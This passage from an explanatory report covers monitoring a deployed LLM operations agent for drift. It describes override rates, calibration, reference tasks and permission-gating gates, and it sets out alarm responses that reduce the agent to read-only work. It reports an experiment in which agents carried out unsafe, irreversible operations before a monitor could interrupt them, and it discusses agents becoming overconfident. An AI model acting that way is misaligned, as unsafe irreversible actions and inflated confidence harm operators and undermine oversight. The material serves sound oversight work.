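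Only the switch to decimals was clearly drift, since the other two problems had probably existed from the start. Kujanpää and colleagues do not report how many problems the reviewing agent missed or how often it raised false alarms, and the agent works on warehouse alarms, not IT incidents. Still, its first problem shows a disadvantage of flexible agents. Code that adapts to a changed field keeps the agent working but removes the error message that would have alerted the team to the change.

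### Overrides, refusals and confidence

Engineers react to the agent's proposals long before anyone confirms the cause of an incident. If they used to reject 10% of the proposals and now reject 25%, either the agent has got worse or the engineers have learned something about the system that the agent doesn't know. The team needs to record edits as well as rejections, because an engineer may approve a proposal after rewriting most of it.

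A falling rejection rate is harder to interpret, because the agent may have improved or the engineers may have stopped reading its proposals. A team could find out by occasionally inserting deliberately wrong proposals, which the software would block from running, and counting how often engineers reject them. Engineers also won't catch an error that comes from an outdated wiki if they rely on the same wiki as the agent.

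Gate refusals increase when an agent starts proposing forbidden actions, for example after a model update, or when someone tightens a policy. To tell these causes apart, the team has to record which rule caused each refusal. If the gate protects only the original payment database, refusals will not increase when the agent starts exposing a copy of it.

An agent's stated confidence is useful mainly when compared with outcomes. Suppose that when an agent reports 90% confidence, it is right 90% of the time in March but only 70% in June. It is now overconfident, and any rule that lets it act alone at 90% or above has become less safe. This comparison needs confirmed outcomes, so it takes as long as counting successes. Operators can see a fall in stated confidence sooner, and it can be a useful warning of unfamiliar incidents. Under concept shift, however, the agent's confidence may not fall,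 because the symptoms look familiar.

### Fixed and renewed reference tasks

The team can find out whether the agent itself has changed without waiting for new incidents. They can keep a reference task set of, say, 100 replayed incidents with known causes, rerun it every week and after every update, and compare the results incident by incident, as in a paired test.

An operator can spend even less to notice that a provider has changed a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent models the single letter "x" every hour and asked for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply. Some providers also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly from request to request, so Chauvin and colleagues compared averages over 24 requests. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, while asking 100 algebra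 questions every hour would cost $332. Another project ran a broader benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Most companies with an operations agent could afford that.

Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes among 189 model services from ten providers. Of these, 34 were in models with public weights, and none were in the 19 services from OpenAI. No provider confirmed the details of a change. The method can detect a change but not whether it made the model worse. It would also have had trouble detecting Anthropic's misrouted requests in August 2025, because at the initial rate of 0.8%, an hourly check would have reached a wrong server about once every five days. Only 23% of the services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection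 in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for similarly cheap checks for customers with no special access to the model.

A reference task set tests more of the agent than the letter "x" does, because it can include the prompt, the harness and the agent's current notes. But a fixed set represents the system as it was when the set was made. If engineers change the log format and the agent stops finding errors in live logs, its score stays the same. The score can even fall when the agent improves, because a prompt rewritten for the new format may work better on live logs but worse on the old logs in the set.

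The team therefore also needs tasks from the current system. It could, for example, keep 60 tasks fixed and replace the other 40 every quarter with recent incidents. If the score on the fixed tasks falls, the agent has probably changed. If the agent does badly only on the new tasks, the system has probably changed, or the new tasks may be harder. Running a saved copy of the old agent on the new tasks can help distinguish these two causes from a change in the agent, as long as the provider still offers the old model.

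*TraceDance* (2026) describes an automatic way to find new test tasks. Programs scan the traces of deployed agents for a particular bad behavior, such as retrying a failed step without reading the log. A small LLM then checks only the matching traces, and the confirmed cases become tests for other models. These tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but a score on them does not estimate an agent's usual success rate, because every task comes from a case where some agent misbehaved.

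If an LLM judge grades the tasks, the team also has to check the judge. Li keeps a fixed set of old answers that people have already scored, and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. Because the answers stay the same, a change in their scores must come from the judge, not the product. With 200 answers, Li's test detected a change to a slightly more lenient judge in almost every run on chat answers. With 50 answers and a quarter as many rescorings, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs. The human scores can also go out of date, for instance if a repair that was correct in March is now dangerous.

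### What an alarm should trigger

There is much less research on what to do after an alarm than on how to raise one. If an agent's actions could do lasting damage, it makes sense to return it to read-only work before investigating. In a small experiment by Wang and colleagues, an agent carried out 32 short workflows, such as changing an order, three times each. The researchers planted a mistake in 72 of the 96 runs. When the agent could correct its work only at the end, the final result was right in 99% of runs, but half of the runs included an unsafe operation. When a monitor could interrupt the agent, 87.5% of runs were safe. In the rest, the agent did something irreversible before the monitor's next check.

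While the agent is read-only, the team can look for the cause, starting with the checks that take the least effort. It can have the judge rescore the old answers, then rerun the fixed tasks, and then try the renewed ones. If the results suggest that the cause is in the system, the team lists what has changed since the last good result and runs a paired test for each likely change. Knowing the exact cause makes the repair easier. In the SkillGuard study, an LLM repaired 10% of outdated skills when told only that they were outdated, and 78% when told which assumption had failed.

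The team should decide in advance the conditions for restoring the agent's authority. It could reasonably require that someone has found and repaired the cause, that the agent passes both the fixed and the renewed tasks, and that it then works in shadow mode for a while. Kujanpää and colleagues use shadow mode before every release. The new version runs on live alarms without affecting anything, and people review the cases where it disagrees with the current one. Once the agent meets the conditions, the team can return permissions one at a time, starting with the actions that are easiest to reverse. If the cause was a material change, the count of actions without a violation restarts from zero.

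When the team finds no cause for an alarm, it cannot wait for live incidents to show that the agent is still reliable, because that would take about as many months as detecting a real decline. If the agent passes the reference tasks and the team finds no relevant change, the alarm was probably false, and the team can restore the agent's permissions under closer supervision.

False alarms will be common. Suppose a team checks ten signals a week, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The team will then get about five false alarms a year. If the agent gets worse twice a year and the signals catch only one of those declines, about five out of six alarms are false.

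These false alarms add little downtime. If each one restricts the agent to read-only work for a week, about five incidents take ten minutes longer each, so five false alarms a year add a little over four hours. The restriction reduces total downtime if it prevents one 13-hour outage every three years. The greater burden is probably on engineers' time and attention, and those who have investigated five false alarms may check the sixth less carefully.

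A team can limit this by matching the response to the evidence and the risk. One unusual signal might only start an automatic run of the reference tasks, which costs some model fees but doesn't wake anyone. After a failed run, or several signals at once, the team could suspend the riskier permissions. The agent can often keep its permission to switch off features, because mistakes there do little harm. With the earlier figures of ten minutes saved and 20 lost, an agent that has fallen from 80% to 70% still saves an average of four minutes per incident.
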